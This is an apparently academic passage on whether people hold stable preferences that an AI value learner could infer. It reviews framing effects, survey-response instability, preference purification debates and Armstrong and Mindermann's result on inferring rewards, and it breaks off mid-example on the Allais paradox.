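Frames can even lead people to take the worse of two options when the framing makes it hard to see which is worse. In another problem from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, 150 students made two choices at the same time, one between a certain gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the other between a certain loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. 73% of them picked the certain gain with the risky loss. Only 3% picked the better combination, the risky gain with the certain loss.

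Adding up the amounts shows that the popular combination is worse:

- certain gain and risky loss: 25% chance to win $240, 75% chance to lose $760
- risky gain and certain loss: 25% chance to win $250, 75% chance to lose $750

The second combination leaves a person $10 better off whether she wins or loses. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 other students the two combinations already added up, every one of them chose it.

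The obvious explanation is that the first group preferred more money, as the second group did, but hadn't done the addition. It would be strange to say that they had no preference between $250 and $240. Tversky and Kahneman got a similar pattern from people who played for real money, so carelessness about imaginary sums doesn't fully explain the first group's choices. However, a learner that saw only the separate decisions might conclude that people prefer the worse package.

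Choices also become more predictable as one option improves. In the experiment by Loomes and Pogrebna, people took the bets less and less often as the sure sum rose:

| Sure sum offered instead | £4 | £6 | £8 | £10 | £12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took the 70% chance of £15 | 92% | 81% | 65% | 28% | 13% |
| Took the 30% chance of £40 | 79% | 60% | 42% | 16% | 9% |

People also responded to the odds. They took the safe bet 98.5% of the time when the risky bet had a 15% chance of paying £40, but less than 18% of the time when that chance was 55%.

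These figures combine the answers of people with different tastes, but individuals can show the same pattern. In 1951 Mosteller and Nogee repeatedly offered people a bet with a one-in-three chance of losing 5 cents and a two-in-three chance of winning a prize, whose size they varied. One man never accepted when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16 cents. In between, his acceptance rate rose with the prize, from 7% to 93%. Someone who tested him only on those middle prizes would have thought him very inconsistent.

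The question stayed the same throughout the experiment, so the results can't show that his answers at either end would hold if it were framed differently. But rewording the question would need a very strong effect to make him turn down a bet he had always accepted, while a slight nudge could change his answer in the middle.

### Preferences that settle with practice

People may also become more consistent as they get used to a type of choice. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) used a task that few people have practised: listening to annoying noises for money. The noises differed in loudness, length and payment. In the main part of the experiment, 84 students were given all 45 possible pairs of ten noises. They chose one noise from each pair and heard it. Then they divided 100 points among the ten to show how much they preferred each.

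Hoeffler and Ariely counted how often students chose a noise that they later rated below the alternative. Students who had first heard sample noises without having to choose between them did this in 35% of their first nine choices and 21% of their last nine. Random choices would have contradicted their ratings about half the time, so these students were somewhat consistent at the start and became more consistent.

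In another experiment, 39 students made 12 choices, each from three microwave ovens, and then rated all the ovens. They contradicted their final ratings in 60% of the first six choices and 49% of the last six. Someone picking at random would miss her favorite two times in three, so the students started only slightly better than chance, and even after improving they contradicted themselves about half the time.

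The measure also favors the later choices, because students made them closer in time to the ratings. If a student's taste had merely drifted during the session, her last choices would still have matched her ratings better than her first ones. So the experiments show that people's answers become more consistent with one another, but not that the final ratings are what the students had preferred all along.

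Confidence is not a reliable sign of a settled preference either. In the noise experiment, some students began with easy choices, in which one noise was as loud and long as the other but paid less, while others began with real trade-offs. Hoeffler and Ariely report that the first group felt more confident in the main part of the experiment but contradicted their later ratings more often. They suggest that the easy choices led these students to overestimate how well they knew their own preferences.

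### Discovering a preference or being trained into one

Plott, who had failed to get rid of preference reversals in 1979, proposed a more hopeful account in 1996. According to his discovered preference hypothesis, people have consistent preferences but have to find out what they are. Their first answers to an unfamiliar question may be impulsive. With practice, feedback and something at stake, they learn what the options are like and choose what they prefer. If he is right, inexperienced students in an experiment are mostly choosing before they have finished learning.

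The markets in which reversals disappeared support him less than they seem to, given the details Slovic reports. Knez and Smith let people trade bets in an experimental market in 1986 and still observed reversals. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien had observed them in 1985 even while using people's inconsistent answers to take their money. Reversals did disappear in experiments by Chu and Chu and by Cox and Grether, but those experiments combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

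A trader penalized for inconsistency can stop losing money by lowering her price for the long shot or by choosing the long shot from then on. These remedies leave her with opposite rankings, so the penalty doesn't determine which answer she should change.

Letting people learn about the bets without punishing them is a fairer test of Plott's idea. In *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Kim and Hoffman let people watch the lotteries played before they made decisions. Afterwards, people who chose the safe bet also priced it higher than the long shot, on average. The usual kind of reversal became less common, but it still happened more often than the opposite kind. Not knowing what a bet is like, the cause Plott would predict, therefore seems to explain some reversals but not all of them.

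Memory may explain part of the consistency that remains. In both of their experiments, Lu and colleagues found fewer reversals when participants correctly recalled their earlier choices. Someone who remembers choosing the safe bet can price it higher just to be consistent. People have many chances to do this in a market that repeats the same bets round after round.

Testing traders on new bets after the market closes could help separate discovery from training. If they have discovered how much they care about good odds compared with big prizes, they should choose and price the new bets consistently too. If they have only learned which answers to repeat, the reversals should return. Another test would run the market with different going prices for different groups. People who are discovering their own values should end up with similar values in every group, while people who are following the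 market should end up close to the price their group saw.

Some changes fit neither account well. Hoeffler and Ariely point out that many people dislike bitter beer at first and come to prefer it after years of drinking lighter kinds. It would be odd to say that such a drinker discovered she had preferred bitter beer all along, since she used to find it unpleasant, and nobody had to penalize her for inconsistency. A learner could have been right about her preference both before and after it changed.

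## Noise in the answers and whether a quantity is being measured

People also give different answers when asked the same question again. A woman who steps on a bathroom scale three times may get readings of 70.2, 69.8 and 70.1 kilograms, but this doesn't mean she has no weight. Someone who rejects step 2 of the argument can likewise say that people already have preferences, and that their answers measure those preferences with some noise.

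Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether noisy answers measure a quantity, because they often ask the same people the same question years apart. Many of their questions are about policy, such as whether the government should provide more or fewer services. Someone who answers is ranking one policy above another, if she has a view at all.

### Answers that changed between interviews

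The Survey Research Center at the University of Michigan interviewed a national panel of Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many of them changed their answers on policy. The political scientist Robert Erikson (1979), in *The SRC Panel Data and Mass Political Attitudes*, points out that the length of the gap hardly mattered. The correlation between answers two years apart was almost as low as the correlation between answers four years apart. (A correlation of 1 means that people's first answers predict their later ones perfectly, and 0 means that they don't help at all.)

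If people had been gradually changing their minds, the correlation should have fallen more over the longer gap. Suppose opinions drifted enough in two years to bring it down to 0.45. If they kept drifting at the same pace, it would be 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20, after four years. Correlations that start low and then barely fall suggest that most of the variation was noise already present in the answers at each interview.

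Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, had a different explanation. He thought a large part of the electorate had no meaningful beliefs, even about issues that politicians had fought over for years. In his "black-and-white" model, some people have fixed opinions and the rest have non-attitudes, so they pick an answer almost at random out of politeness. Someone who picks at random is no less consistent after four years than after two, so the model also explains the correlations. If Converse was right, a value learner would have nothing to track when it asked people with non-attitudes about those issues.

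### True scores and errors

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, explained the same data without supposing that so many people lacked opinions. His model resembles classical test theory, which psychologists developed to analyse test results. They write each answer as a sum:

observed answer = true score + error

The errors average out to zero and have nothing to do with the true score or with each other. A woman whose true score on foreign aid is 4 out of 5 might say 3 in one interview and 5 in the next. The reliability of a question is the share of the variation between people's answers that comes from their true scores:

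reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

If the true scores and the errors each have a variance of 1, the reliability is 1/2. The correlation between two interviews will then be 0.5 even if nobody's true score has changed, because the errors in the two interviews are uncorrelated. The correlation can therefore be low even when people's opinions are stable.

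With three interviews, a researcher can separate noise from real change. The sociologist David Heise published a method for this in 1969. Suppose the correlation is 0.45 between one interview and the next, and 0.405 between the first and the last. Noise lowers all of these correlations by the same factor, while changes of opinion add up over time:

0.45 = reliability × stability over two years

0.405 = reliability × stability over two years × stability over two years

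Dividing the second line by the first gives a stability of 0.9, so the reliability must be 0.5. Over four years, the true scores correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, although the answers correlate at only about 0.4.

Researchers use similar reasoning to correct the correlation between two questions, a method called correction for attenuation. They divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two questions' reliabilities. If answers about school aid and health insurance correlate at 0.3, and the questions have reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.9, the corrected correlation is 0.3/√(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

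When Achen applied his estimates of error to Converse's findings, he attributed nearly all the inconsistency to vague questions. Erikson also found that true attitudes were quite stable, with an average correlation of about 0.84 over four years. He added that people can still change a good deal in the long run. Over 32 years, the same rate of change would lower the correlation to about 0.25.

But these calculations don't identify the source of the errors. They count anything that fails to repeat as error, including guesses by people with no opinion, so blaming the questions requires further evidence. Achen and Erikson looked for it by comparing different kinds of people. If non-attitudes caused most of the noise, people who followed politics should have given much steadier answers. Achen found only slight differences across the population, and Erikson estimated that errors were slightly larger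 among the politically sophisticated.

### Averaging many questions

Another way to deal with noise is to ask more questions. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged people's answers to many questions on the same subject, such as the government's role in the economy. If the errors are independent, averaging four answers cuts the variance of the error to a quarter. If the true scores and the errors in single answers both have a variance of 1, the reliability rises from 1/2 to 1/(1 + 1/4), or 0.8.

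Ansolabehere and colleagues found that averaging answers to more questions steadily increased stability, which could come close to that of party identification. The averages also predicted people's votes for president much better than single questions did. People who answered every question at random would not show either pattern.

Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, reply that averaging reduces random noise from any source, so it can't show that the questions caused the noise. In a panel of Americans interviewed in 1972 and 1976, they found that averaging four economic questions instead of using one raised the correlation between the interviews from 0.43 to 0.61. They then sorted people by whether they knew which presidential candidate was further to the left on each of the four issues. The correlation was 0.88 among those who got all four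 right in both interviews, but 0.36 among those who got none right, even after averaging.

Everyone had answered the same questions, so vague wording alone can't explain this gap. Freeder and colleagues found similar gaps in other American and British panels, and estimate that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. They think earlier researchers missed the pattern by comparing people on general political knowledge, which is a poor guide to whether someone knows which positions go together.

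Freeder and colleagues' result is strong evidence that much of the instability is in people's opinions, but it doesn't show that the steady group had worked out what they thought about each policy. Freeder and colleagues allow that some people may take their positions from their party, or recall the party's position when an interviewer asks.

Averages are also weaker evidence of people's views on particular policies than they seem. A man may consistently lean towards smaller government without having a settled view on public health insurance. A learner that averaged his answers could correctly identify his general leaning, but there would be no settled view on health insurance for it to find.

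### Several reasons and one answer

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) think most people have reasons, which they call considerations, on both sides of most issues. In their account, people answer a question by averaging the considerations that come to mind, and those they have thought about recently are more likely to do so. They reject both the idea that unstable answers are mostly random guesses and the idea that such answers conceal fixed attitudes.

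A teacher in one study emphatically wanted more government spending because schools were in crisis. A month later, the teacher wanted spending cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention the schools. The teacher seems to have cared about both the schools and the size of government, but thought of only one at a time. Neither answer looks like a random guess or a misunderstanding of the question.

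Suppose 80% of a woman's considerations favor more government services and 20% favor fewer. If she bases each answer on one consideration picked at random, the chance that two of her answers differ is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. If she instead thinks of three considerations and goes with the majority, she favors more services about 90% of the time, and the chance that two answers differ drops to about 19%. So Zaller and Feldman can explain why people who have thought more about an issue tend to give steadier answers. They write that most opinions have "both a central tendency and a variance."

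They tested their theory in 1987 by having interviewers ask people what came to mind about three issues: guaranteed jobs, government services and aid to black Americans. They interviewed 457 people in May and 360 in June. When people explained an answer they had just given, between 36% and 48% showed some ambivalence, depending on the issue. When they had to discuss the issue before answering, about 75% did.

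People whose remarks all pointed the same way in both interviews usually gave steadier answers. Among those who explained their answers after giving them, 91% of people with only one-sided remarks gave the same answer on guaranteed jobs in June as in May. Only half of those with evenly divided remarks did, though there were just seven of them. Remarks from a single interview hardly predicted who would switch, which suggests that people often don't notice the conflict while they are answering.

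Zaller and Feldman predicted that people who had to discuss an issue before answering would call more considerations to mind and give steadier answers a month later. The prediction failed, and among the less politically aware, those who discussed the issue first were less consistent. The comparison was flawed, because only one version of the interview offered people an explicit way to say they had no interest in the issue. But Zaller and Feldman also mention experiments by the psychologist Timothy Wilson in which asking people to explain their attitudes made their reports less reliable. If that is right, a learner can't assume that making people give reasons will bring it closer to what they prefer.

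In Zaller and Feldman's theory, people put their answers together when asked, which supports step 2 of the argument. The theory gives less support to step 4, because the woman's mix of considerations exists before the question and a learner could be wrong about it. But the mix is not the same as a preference, because she may never have considered everything together. If she did, one strong reason against more spending might outweigh four weak reasons for it, and her most frequent answer would then be a poor guide to her considered view.

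### Fifty-nine surveys and a 23% switching rate

Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, collected evidence from 59 surveys. Most of their questions asked people to choose between two options, such as two imaginary candidates, after reading a table of their features. After a few similar questions, people saw the first one again. They had almost certainly learned nothing relevant in the moments between, and they didn't seem to notice that the question was repeated. When Clayton and colleagues used this design in an earlier study, none of their 9,472 respondents mentioned the repetition.

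Across 53 of the surveys, an average of 23.0% of people changed their answer to the identical question. If everybody had flipped a coin each time, half would have changed. Jenke and King also looked at a 1948 study of voters in Elmira, New York, and estimated that between 11% and 33% had changed their reported vote choice within a month. The midpoint, 22%, is almost the same as the 23.0% average in the surveys. People's answers don't seem to have become steadier despite decades of work on writing better questions.

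Jenke and King then tested whether better questions would help. In four experiments, they compared questions from a long-running American election survey with improved versions. One of the originals asked about two things at once, for example, and others lacked labels for the possible answers. With the improved versions, people switched slightly more often on two questions and slightly less often on the other two, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

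Jenke and King also tested whether people switched because the preceding question had made them think of different things. Some people got the same lead-in question both times, and others got different ones. The five lead-ins included some suggesting that voters should prefer candidates of a certain age, race or gender. The lead-ins changed which candidates people chose, but people who got the same one twice switched almost as often as those who got different ones.

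That makes sense if a lead-in pushes both answers in the same direction. Jenke and King say that, for the same reason, adding the word "baby" to a question about abortion might produce many more pro-life answers without making people less consistent. So a survey can be badly biased and still get consistent answers.

Jenke and King conclude that much of the switching comes from "intrinsic human stochasticity", meaning randomness in people themselves. They ran eight experiments to see whether people still choose unpredictably when they know which option is probably better. In one, they told people that candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, and candidate B a one in four chance. They then asked people to vote for A or B in races for each of four offices.

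A voter has the best chance of getting the better candidate by voting for A every time, which is right 75% of the time. If she instead votes for A three times in four, to match the odds, she will be right only 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time. In this experiment, 45% of people didn't follow the better strategy, and the average across all eight experiments was 50.5%. People still departed from the better strategy after Jenke and King checked their understanding of the instructions and corrected their mistakes.

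These experiments show that many people don't consistently pick the option they have been told is probably better, but they are weaker evidence that those people's choices are random. A woman who gives A three votes and B one may be spreading her bets on purpose, and she might split her votes the same way if someone asked her again.

Other experiments in the paper show more directly what makes people switch:

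- **Time.** When people had only two seconds to answer, about half of them switched. With six seconds, 26% did. In a separate analysis without time limits, the rate levelled off at about 22% among people who took ten seconds or more.
- **Distraction.** People who said they had been very preoccupied before the survey switched about 13 percentage points more often than people who had not been preoccupied at all, 21% of whom switched. People who admitted that their minds had wandered also switched more often.
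- **Where people looked.** Jenke and King used web-based eye tracking to compare how people read the same table on the two occasions. People whose eyes followed more different paths were more likely to change their answer.
- **Age.** The oldest group switched 11 percentage points less often than the youngest, although older people took longer to answer.

Answers also varied more when questions were complicated. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, but 53% changed their answer to a long question about environmental regulation with a seven-point scale. Two random picks from seven options would differ about 86% of the time, so the 53% is less dramatic than it looks. Still, it suggests that Jenke and King draw too sharp a line between noisy people and flawed questions. A distracted reader may answer a simple question consistently but not a confusing one, and it would be arbitrary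 to blame only the reader.

They also conclude that people have clear preferences on many issues. They can't establish this from their surveys, because they define a preference as a fixed state that indicates which option is better for the person, and so assume from the start that people have one. They cite other evidence, including decades of systematic survey findings and the frequent failure of campaigns to change people's minds. But they acknowledge that we would observe the same things whether people had lasting dispositions or formed judgments when needed. So their paper is good evidence about why answers vary, but much weaker evidence about whether people had preferences before answering.

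### Two towns with the same switching rate

Even the 23% figure is compatible with very different populations. Imagine a town where everyone has a favorite between two candidates and names that favorite about 87% of the time. Write p for the chance that a person gives one answer and 1 − p for the chance that she gives the other. If her answers are independent, the chance that two of them differ is:

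2p(1 − p) = 2 × 0.87 × 0.13 ≈ 0.23

In a second town, 54% of people always give the same answer and the other 46% flip a coin each time. If everyone is asked twice, half of the coin-flippers will change their answer, so 23% of this town will also switch. The first town is a simple version of Achen's picture, in which everybody has an attitude and reports it with some error. The second is a simple version of Converse's.

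Asking a third time doesn't help. In the first town, the chance that a person gives the same answer three times is p³ + (1 − p)³, or 65.5%. In the second, the 54% who never waver always do this, and so do a quarter of the coin-flippers, who make up another 11.5% of the town, so the total is also 65.5%. If the two candidates are equally popular within each town, every possible sequence of three answers is as common in one town as in the other, so researchers with three interviews, like those in the 1950s panel, could not tell the towns apart from the answers to this question.

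The towns come apart only at the fourth asking:

| Times asked | Same answer every time, if everyone leans 87 to 13 | Same answer every time, if 46% flip coins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| 4 | 56.6% | 59.8% |
| 10 | 24% | 54% |

With four askings, the difference is only about three points, roughly the margin of error in a sample of 1,000 people. Ten askings would make the difference obvious, but by then people would probably remember their earlier answers, so their new ones would no longer be independent. Developers who ask each person each question only once can't calculate the switching rate.

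The difference between the towns matters for value learning. A learner could be right or wrong about which candidate each person in the first town favors, but nearly half of the people in the second would have no preference for it to get right, at least on this question.

Suppose a researcher could ask a woman the same question hundreds of times without her remembering, and she chose candidate A 87% of the time. That would rule out her choosing by the flip of a fair coin. But she might have a fixed preference for A that she misreports 13% of the time, or she might answer from whichever consideration comes to mind, and 87% of the time that consideration favors A. Both would produce the same pattern, however many times the researcher repeated the question.

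### What makes a true score more than an average

In classical test theory, a person's true score is the average answer she would give if she were asked the same question repeatedly without earlier answers affecting later ones. By this definition, even someone who answers at random has a true score. Erikson noticed this while working through Converse's model. On a question about power and housing, the people without opinions had a 58.6% chance of answering "pro", and he remarked that one could call this their true position. He therefore considered "non-attitude" technically a misnomer.

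An anti-realist can accept true scores of this sort, because they are only facts about how people would answer a particular question. So the stability that Achen and Erikson find in true scores doesn't by itself show that anyone had a preference before the interview.

It would be better evidence if very different methods produced the same ranking. One of the umpires compared values to body temperature. We believe in body temperature partly because mercury and infrared thermometers give roughly similar readings, and partly because a high reading predicts other things, such as shivering. If a woman's choices, ratings and prices all put one option first, and she also picks it when nobody is studying her, a preference is a good explanation for the agreement. If each method gives a steady but different answer, we have several true scores and no reason to think that any of them is her preference.

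Some political opinions do fairly well by this standard. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* analysed panels from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s with a technique that separates the effect of the issue on people's answers from the effect of the method of asking. It found surprisingly stable preferences in many areas of policy, among both more and less sophisticated people. Averaged answers also predict votes, which is some evidence that they measure something real. But people who take both their opinions and their votes from their party would produce the same link, so the averages may measure party loyalty more than policy preferences.

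The bets from the Las Vegas casino are poor evidence that the answers measure a quantity, because the gamblers' choices and prices were almost unrelated. Repeating both questions would at best have given each gambler one reliable score for choosing and another for pricing. The keyboard and the trackball are better evidence, since most students offered more for the keyboard whatever their social security number. But both offers were prices, and the evidence would be more convincing if the students also chose the keyboard when they could take only one.

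Developers could run similar checks on chatbot ratings. If people pick short answers over long ones when comparing pairs, developers could test whether those people also rate short answers higher when they see each answer separately, and whether they return to the chatbot that gives shorter answers when they have work to do. If a learner's scores predicted all three behaviors, that would be better evidence that it was tracking a preference than if they predicted only more choices between pairs.

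Averaging doesn't help when a frame shifts people's answers in the same direction every time. Zaller and Feldman describe a Cold War experiment in which 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73% among people who had first answered a question about letting American reporters into Russia. However many times pollsters repeated the survey, their average would settle near 73% if they always asked about American reporters first, and near 37% if they never asked that question.

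Some of this shift may not be a mistake. A woman might want to admit Russian reporters only if Russia admits American ones, and the first question reminds her of that condition. *Nonseparable Preferences, Measurement Error, and Unstable Survey Responses* reports two survey experiments in which preferences like hers, where what someone wants on one issue depends on what happens on another, explained why question order mattered. Another woman might say yes because she has just demanded access for American reporters and doesn't want to look unfair. Both women would give the same answer every time the pollsters used that order, so repeating the survey would not reveal which of them had been swayed by the frame.

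## Systematic framing effects and the search for a true preference beneath them

Averaging doesn't remove the effect of a frame, but someone who believes in latent preferences might hope to subtract it. The owner of a bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy can subtract the error because she can discover it by weighing something whose weight she already knows. Nobody can isolate the effect of a frame this way, because every answer comes under some frame and there is no unframed answer to check the others against.

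### One unknown too many

Suppose for simplicity that one woman would choose the certain program in the disease problem with the same probabilities as the two groups of students, 72% when the wording mentions lives saved and 22% when it mentions deaths. To describe her, we need to add a term for the wording to the value learners' choice formula. Let d be the utility of the certain program minus the utility of the gamble, and let b be the push that a wording gives towards the certain program:

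P(certain program) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d + b)))

Running the formula backwards gives one equation for each wording:

d + b(lives) = ln(72/28) ≈ 0.94

d + b(deaths) = ln(22/78) ≈ −1.27

There are two equations and three unknowns. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the two pushes differ by about 2.21, but d cancels out. To get a figure for d, someone has to assume something about the pushes:

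| Assumption | d | Chance of choosing the certain program without any push |
|---|---|---|
| The wording about lives is neutral | 0.94 | 72% |
| The wording about deaths is neutral | −1.27 | 22% |
| The two pushes are equal and opposite | −0.16 | 46% |
| Both wordings push towards the gamble, by 1.06 and 3.27 | 2 | 88% |

Every row fits the data perfectly, but the program she prefers differs between rows. Asking more students would make the 72% and the 22% more precise, but it wouldn't help anyone choose a row. A third wording would add a third equation, but it would also add a third framing effect to estimate.

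Splitting the difference between framings is as much an assumption as the alternatives, though it may look more cautious. If one thermometer reads 37 degrees and another reads 41, the patient's temperature need not be 39, because one of them may be broken.

### Treating frames as mistakes

Many behavioural economists supply the missing assumption by classifying some choices as mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise this approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), calling it preference purification after a phrase of the philosopher Daniel Hausman. The economist treats a choice as a mistake if it depends on something irrelevant, then works out what the person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein take correct reasoning to mean choosing with full attention, complete information,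 unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

Purification is fairly uncontroversial when something besides the person's own choices shows which option is better. Infante and colleagues accept the example of energy companies that sell an identical product at different tariffs. Customers often fail to pick the cheapest supplier when the tariffs are complicated, and it is reasonable to assume they would rather pay less.

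In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), some students received a coffee mug and said whether they would sell it at various prices. Others said whether they would rather have a mug or various sums of money. Both groups would go home with either a mug or cash, but the median value of the mug was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. Having just received a mug is a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, so the gap seems to reflect a mistake. But as Infante and colleagues point out, we can't tell from the gap whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

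Economists who model such choices often assume from the start which preferences are the true ones. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013) describe shoppers who give extra weight to whatever stands out about a product, such as the price of a bottle of wine. They assume that without this distortion a shopper would weigh price and quality equally. Sugden (2015), in *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, objects that the model can explain what shoppers buy without the assumption that any set of weights is correct.

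He also doubts that equal attention is well defined. Someone choosing between an apple and a chocolate bar might count the effect on her weight as one consideration, or count health and slimness as two. If she gave every consideration equal attention, the apple would do better if she counted two.

### Joe in the cafeteria

Purification works only if correct reasoning gives the same answer under every frame. Infante and colleagues question this by imagining a customer, Joe, who takes either cream cake or fruit from a cafeteria counter, whichever is displayed more prominently. They adapted the case from Sunstein and Thaler, who used a cafeteria to argue that whoever arranges the food can't avoid influencing what people eat.

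Infante and colleagues invent SuperReasoner to find out what Joe would choose if he made no mistakes. SuperReasoner has Joe's tastes and feelings, but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He still has to decide how much enjoyment is worth how much health, and Infante and colleagues know of no calculation that would determine the answer.

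Neither choosing the cake nor choosing the fruit is a logical error. If SuperReasoner's reasoning doesn't settle which is better, he can take whatever is at the front, as he is inclined to, without breaking any rule of reasoning. His choices will then depend on the layout of the counter, just as Joe's do.

If a perfectly rational person must rank every pair of options, the imaginary SuperReasoner would have to fill the gap by making up a preference, perhaps arbitrarily. That wouldn't show that Joe had that preference all along.

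Infante and colleagues say that economists who purify preferences treat each person as if she had an inner rational agent, whose preferences are always consistent but who can act only through a faulty psychological shell. Infante and colleagues doubt that this agent can be found in the slow, reflective thinking that some psychologists contrast with fast, automatic thinking. In their view, slow thinking evolved later and seems mainly to help fast thinking with difficult problems, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to produce a complete set of preferences by itself.

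Their argument shows only that sound reasoning might leave Joe's choice open, because they simply assume that SuperReasoner can't rank cake and fruit. If Joe cared enough about his health, a careful look at the facts would settle the choice.

### Regret in front of the mirror

*On the Econ within* (Hausman, 2016) defends purification for cases like this one. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman takes this as evidence that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets. We can then infer that Joe prefers fruit to sweets without imagining that he has an Econ inside him (Thaler and Sunstein's name for the perfectly rational people in economics textbooks).

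Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer that regret depends on context too. Joe regrets the cake when he is no longer hungry and is looking at his waistline in the mirror. But if he had reached the cafeteria counter without enough money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit. Their Joe also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people can be too strict about their resolutions. Asking him which situation brings out his true self may not help, because his answer could depend on the situation he is in when asked.

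This is a good reason not to treat any single regret as decisive, but one regret may last longer than the other. Suppose Joe regrets the cake that evening, the next morning and even when he next walks past the counter hungry, but stops regretting the fruit by the time he leaves the cafeteria. Most of his judgments would then favor the fruit. Hausman's inference is much more convincing in this case than it would be if Joe changed his mind whenever his surroundings changed.

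The two sides also disagree less than it may seem. Infante and colleagues conclude that there is "no general reason to expect" people to have latent preferences that don't depend on context, which allows that some such preferences may exist. They acknowledge that Hausman is more cautious than many behavioural economists about where purification applies, and he denies that sound reasoning must produce a complete ranking. Thoma (2023) says in *Reply to Hausman* that Hausman has also conceded that the constraints of decision theory are idealizations.

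### Purification without an inner agent

Some defenders of purification avoid assuming an inner agent by defining purified preferences without reference to a process of reasoning. On their definition, a person's purified preferences are the ones she would have if her beliefs, intentions and preferences were consistent with one another but otherwise as close as possible to her actual ones. These preferences need not already exist inside her. For example, suppose Joe intends to stay healthy and believes that this requires taking the fruit, but still intends to take the cake. We can make him consistent by replacing his intention to take the cake.

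However, dropping Joe's intention to stay healthy would also make him consistent, and that is only one change too. Defenders of this definition acknowledge such ties and suggest breaking them with general knowledge about what is good for people. That may be sensible advice for whoever runs the cafeteria, but a learner that followed it would be relying on a view about what is good for Joe just where his own attitudes don't settle the question.

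The disease problem produces the same kind of tie. If a woman chooses the certain program under one wording and the gamble under the other, changing either answer would make her consistent.

In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) also denies that purification needs an inner agent. In the theories he defends, a person is better off when she gets what she would prefer on the basis of accurate information and considered judgment. He admits that some versions merely assume people have such preferences, but argues that economists can check whether a preference is informed and consistent without knowing what mental process produced it.

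Fumagalli recommends using several kinds of evidence. Economists can ask factual questions to see whether people understood their options, track their eyes to see whether they looked at all of them, and find out whether they want to revise inconsistent choices. If the amount someone would pay still varies with the frame, economists can report a range. If one person gave both median values for the mug, the range would be $3.12 to $7.12.

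He grants that economists may be unable to reconstruct preferences when people are inconsistent about nearly everything, though he thinks this is rare. He also accepts that reconstructing them typically requires assumptions about what welfare is.

Reporting a range is more honest than picking one end, but in the disease problem, a range from 22% to 72% wouldn't tell a learner which program the woman prefers. Anyone reporting it also has to assume that the true figure lies between the two observed ones, and the true figure would be 88% if both wordings pushed her towards the gamble.

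### Four accounts of the same customer

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result about inferring preferences from behaviour. They model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives the value she places on each action in each situation, and the planner, which includes all her biases and limitations, turns those values into behaviour. A learner has to infer both from her behaviour alone. They make this as easy as possible by assuming the learner already knows what she would do in every situation.

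Even then, her behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because we can pair any rewards with a planner that ignores them and always produces the behaviour she shows. In the disease problem, we could likewise choose any value for d and adjust the two pushes to fit.

Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, might seem to rule out such contrived accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't, because some of the contrived accounts are among the simplest. Suppose Joe always takes whatever is at the front of the counter. We could explain this in at least four ways:

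- He doesn't care what he eats, and his habit is to take what is at the front.
- He wants whatever is at the front, and always does what he most wants.
- He wants whatever is at the back, and always does what he least wants.
- He prefers fruit because he cares about his health, but when he is hungry and the cake is at the front, it distracts him.

The first three are short because each needs little more than a description of what Joe does. The fourth sounds most like a real person, but it also requires information about his health, his hunger and what catches his attention, so a learner that favored short explanations would tend to reject it.

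The length of an explanation depends on the programming language it is written in. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could invent a language in which the realistic account is a single character. They therefore limit this part of their argument to reasonable languages, though there is no agreement on exactly which languages count as reasonable. The result that any reward function fits the behaviour doesn't depend on the choice of language.

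Neither result supports anti-realism. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the person has a reward function and show that her behaviour doesn't reveal which one. They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people value or how they go wrong, which it can't get from observation alone. They add that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so we must already share some of these assumptions.

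### Letting people reconsider

People's judgments are plausibly more trustworthy when they understand their options and have seen them under both frames. This is an assumption, because what Joe says after thinking it over is only more behaviour, which a learner could attribute to another bias. But anyone who accepts the assumption can use several kinds of evidence that choices alone don't provide.

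The simplest way to test whether a wording misled someone is a comprehension check. After a woman reads that the certain program will save 200 of the 600 people, an experimenter could ask her how many will die. If she says that nobody will, she has misunderstood the program, and we can discount her choice. If she correctly says 400 but still switches programs when the wording changes, we need another way to decide which wording misled her, if either did.

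The statistician Leonard Savage famously relied on his own second thoughts. The economist Maurice Allais had asked him to choose in two situations, which Infante and colleagues describe:

- Situation 1: $500,000 for certain, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing
- Situation 2: an 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000

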